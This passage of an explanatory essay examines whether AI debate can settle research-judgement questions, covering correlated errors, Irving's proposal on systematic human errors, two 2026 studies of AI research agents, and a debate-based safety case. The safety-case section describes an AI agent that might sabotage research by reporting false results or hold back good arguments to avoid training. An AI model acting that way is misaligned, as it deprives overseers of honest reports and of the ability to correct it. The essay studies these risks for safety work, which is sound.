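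The fourth question involves more human judgement. Li and colleagues would settle it by their majority vote of published papers. Under their definition, such a rule can reject a set of subclaims whose connection to the main claim is hard to verify, even if the connection is real. In the breakfast study, Bob could object that 66 favourable papers about city schools are weak evidence about rural ones. If the judge can't tell whether he is right, the safe course is to reject the argument, so Alice can't use it to defend her assumption even if the assumption is true.

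### Reasons with no agreed total

Alice might argue that the result matters because the effect is large, no earlier study measured it and breakfasts are cheap. The judge can check each of these claims. But people who accept all three may still disagree about whether the result matters, because they have no common rule for deciding that from the claims.

The same problem affects the choice of the next study. Suppose the ministry rates two studies from 0 to 10 on importance, affordability and chance of success. Study X gets 9, 3 and 3, and study Y gets 5, 5 and 6. Y wins by 16 to 15 if all three ratings count equally, but X wins by 24 to 21 if importance counts double. Alice and Bob can agree on every rating and still have to argue about the weights. Decomposition stops helping here, because splitting the question into more ratings only gives them more weights to argue about.

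Evidence can also be hard to combine when errors in different studies are connected. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider plans to let AI agents take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. At the end of such a project, someone has to combine many studies into one estimate of how likely a new system is to be safe. The studies may all be wrong for the same reason, and errors can be connected across a group of papers even when no two papers in it have connected errors.

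Correlation between errors can greatly change the chance that a conclusion is wrong. Suppose a conclusion is right if at least six of ten studies are right, and each study has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the conclusion is wrong about 3 per cent of the time. If all ten studies depend on the same assumption, it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. In the worst case, whenever any study is wrong, exactly five are, though not always the same five, and the conclusion is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The stability measure ρ is 2 here, which gives the upper limit of 40 per cent. A judge can use that limit to reject a weak argument, but someone deciding whether to release a system needs to know whether the risk is 3 per cent or 40 per cent.

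In many fields, later results correct mistakes like this. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to abandon the idea. The judge of a debate about what to study next can't wait 18 years for an answer, and nobody sees what the rejected study would have found. In alignment research, a mistake may become obvious only after a company has released a dangerous system.

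Asking experts doesn't necessarily settle the matter sooner. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If the procedure is simply to ask an expert whether the result matters, and experts split evenly, the debate protocol for uncertain human judgement doesn't help, because its guarantee requires a clear majority for one answer.

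### When people share a mistake

Asking more people helps when they disagree, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight method, and they warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

Irving proposed a partial remedy in 2025, in UK AISI's post on systematic human errors. He assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then overrule people on that share of questions:

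1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a share ε of them.
2. The debate runs as usual, but when it reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when she has an argument that holds even if the answers to any such share of the questions are wrong. Suppose people tend to overrate surprising results. Bob could mark every question about whether a result is surprising and reverse the answers. Alice would then have to show that the breakfast study matters even if its result is unsurprising.

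A list of all the marked questions would be too long to write down. Irving suggests asking a saved copy of Bob about each question instead, as in cross-examination. The judge tests the copy on a random sample to make sure it doesn't mark too many questions. But the copy has to work out a great deal before the debate starts, and Irving leaves open how well the proposal would work for debaters with limited computing power.

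The meaning of ε also depends on which questions it covers. People may correctly answer 99 per cent of the questions they normally face, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions that fall mostly in the other 1 per cent. The human answers that decide debates could then be wrong much more often than 1 per cent of the time.

Bob can undermine honest arguments too. A commenter on the post imagined debates about whether particular computer programs ever stop running. Questions about any one program are a tiny share of all such questions, so Bob could rewrite every answer relevant to that program. He could do the same to the breakfast study if the limit is measured against everything people are ever asked.

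The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answers. The reply suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of larger expert teams that take more time. Another option was to raise ε until debates stop being useful, then lower it slightly. That would find the largest error rate the system can tolerate, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

### Two tests of AI researchers

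Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that much depends on having a clear measure of success. The main experiments in both used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data of an unexpected kind. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run its language model, and extra computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

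The agents handled the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But reviewers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choices. In the personas project, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours on three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and found that none worked. It then concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

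A debate could probably catch that last error. The agent's AI reviewer had already objected that six hand-designed statistics couldn't support the conclusion. But the reviewer mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Bob could win a debate with the same objection without showing Alice which experiment to run instead. The AI reviewer also rejected every draft it saw, so its verdicts don't show whether it could recognise a good paper.

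Chen, Wen and Kirchner instead gave their agents a numerical target. People chose ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief), and each fault had three to five tests. The agents' score on a test was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Raising a score from 40 to 70 out of 100, for example, closes half the gap. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve even one test scored zero.

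The best methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

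So the same model did well when people had already decided what counted as success, and poorly when it had to judge for itself what would make a good study. This supports the view that agents now struggle more with research judgement than with engineering. But one study let agents learn from hundreds of short experiments, while the other required a complete paper from one long project, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the failure came from poor judgement.

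Two projects are too few to establish how often agents fail. If agents wrote an acceptable paper half the time, both attempts would still fail a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that AI agents had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. Another run on the second question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems, so a single model or tool is unlikely to explain the result. Neither study tested whether debate would improve an agent's choices.

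### A safety case that relies on research questions

Plans to use debate in AI safety research depend on some of these choices. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and the company then resets the datacentre.

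Debate would have to settle questions such as these:

- Is this answer true?
- Is this the right next action for answering the research question?
- Does the finished paper contain untrue claims?
- Is the paper informative about the original question?

Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, but choosing the next action and deciding whether a paper is informative still take research judgement. They acknowledge that research taste and plans "may be hard to defend deductively". If Alice has no stable argument for a plan, the debate should return no answer. That is safer than a wrong answer, but it makes the agent less useful for choosing a plan.

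The rest of the safety case relies on several assumptions:

- Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing strategy. In particular, the agent hasn't held back good arguments to stop training from reinforcing them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.
- Human answers are accurate enough to reward correct claims, and small errors in them don't change the conclusion.
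- Training continues while the agent is in use, which keeps its error rate low as its work changes.
- A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

They would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passes them all. If a false paper has a 20 per cent chance of passing one debate, its chance of passing five independent debates is about 0.03 per cent. But if the judges share a mistake that lets it pass, it may pass all five almost as often as it passes one.

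Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later noted that deciding whether a new system is safe requires judging how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. Debaters can split that question, but some of the parts will also require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment research. They also warn that the errors remaining after training on human approval will mainly be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

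### Turning judgements into predictions

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal proofs. He calls alignment research of this kind empirical, and thinks people are fairly good at evaluating it. He contrasts it with conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where neither experiments nor proofs help much and people mainly have to think about whether an idea is right. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because scientists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

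On this view, Alice may be able to defend a judgement without giving all her reasons, if it leads to predictions. She could predict that a study of 200 other schools will find at least half the effect, instead of arguing that the breakfast result matters. She could also predict which of two small pilot studies will reduce the uncertainty more, instead of arguing for study X. If the ministry runs the pilots and scores many such predictions, it learns how far to trust her judgement, much as a hospital can test a diagnostic system on old scans.

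Researchers could also make the feedback faster. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training models to forecast whether an experiment will work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, then comparing their choices with what happened. Carlsmith adds that AI systems doing empirical research could test and improve oversight methods, including those for evaluating conceptual work.

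A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual insight. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both measurements would only reproduce the disagreement. To resolve it, someone had to realise that one figure rested on a wrong assumption, because the chemicals leave the gap between the cells before the cells reabsorb them. Carlsmith replied that once an AI system suggests this explanation, scientists can probably test it.

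The reader's next objection was harder to answer. People can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing a specific important idea, but they can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith pointed out that other fields have the same difficulty. If an AI system proposes a better design for a language model, engineers can measure the improvement without knowing whether an even better design exists. This is a good reply if the aim is to make progress, but it is weaker for a safety assessment, where one overlooked problem can make the conclusion wrong.

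Predictions are also only as useful as the outcomes they predict. A second study may confirm that breakfasts improve attendance, but the ministry still has to decide whether attendance was the right thing to measure. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same limit in alignment research. A model could learn to predict the results of every existing honesty test, but if those tests don't measure honesty reliably, its predictions won't show whether a new system is honest.
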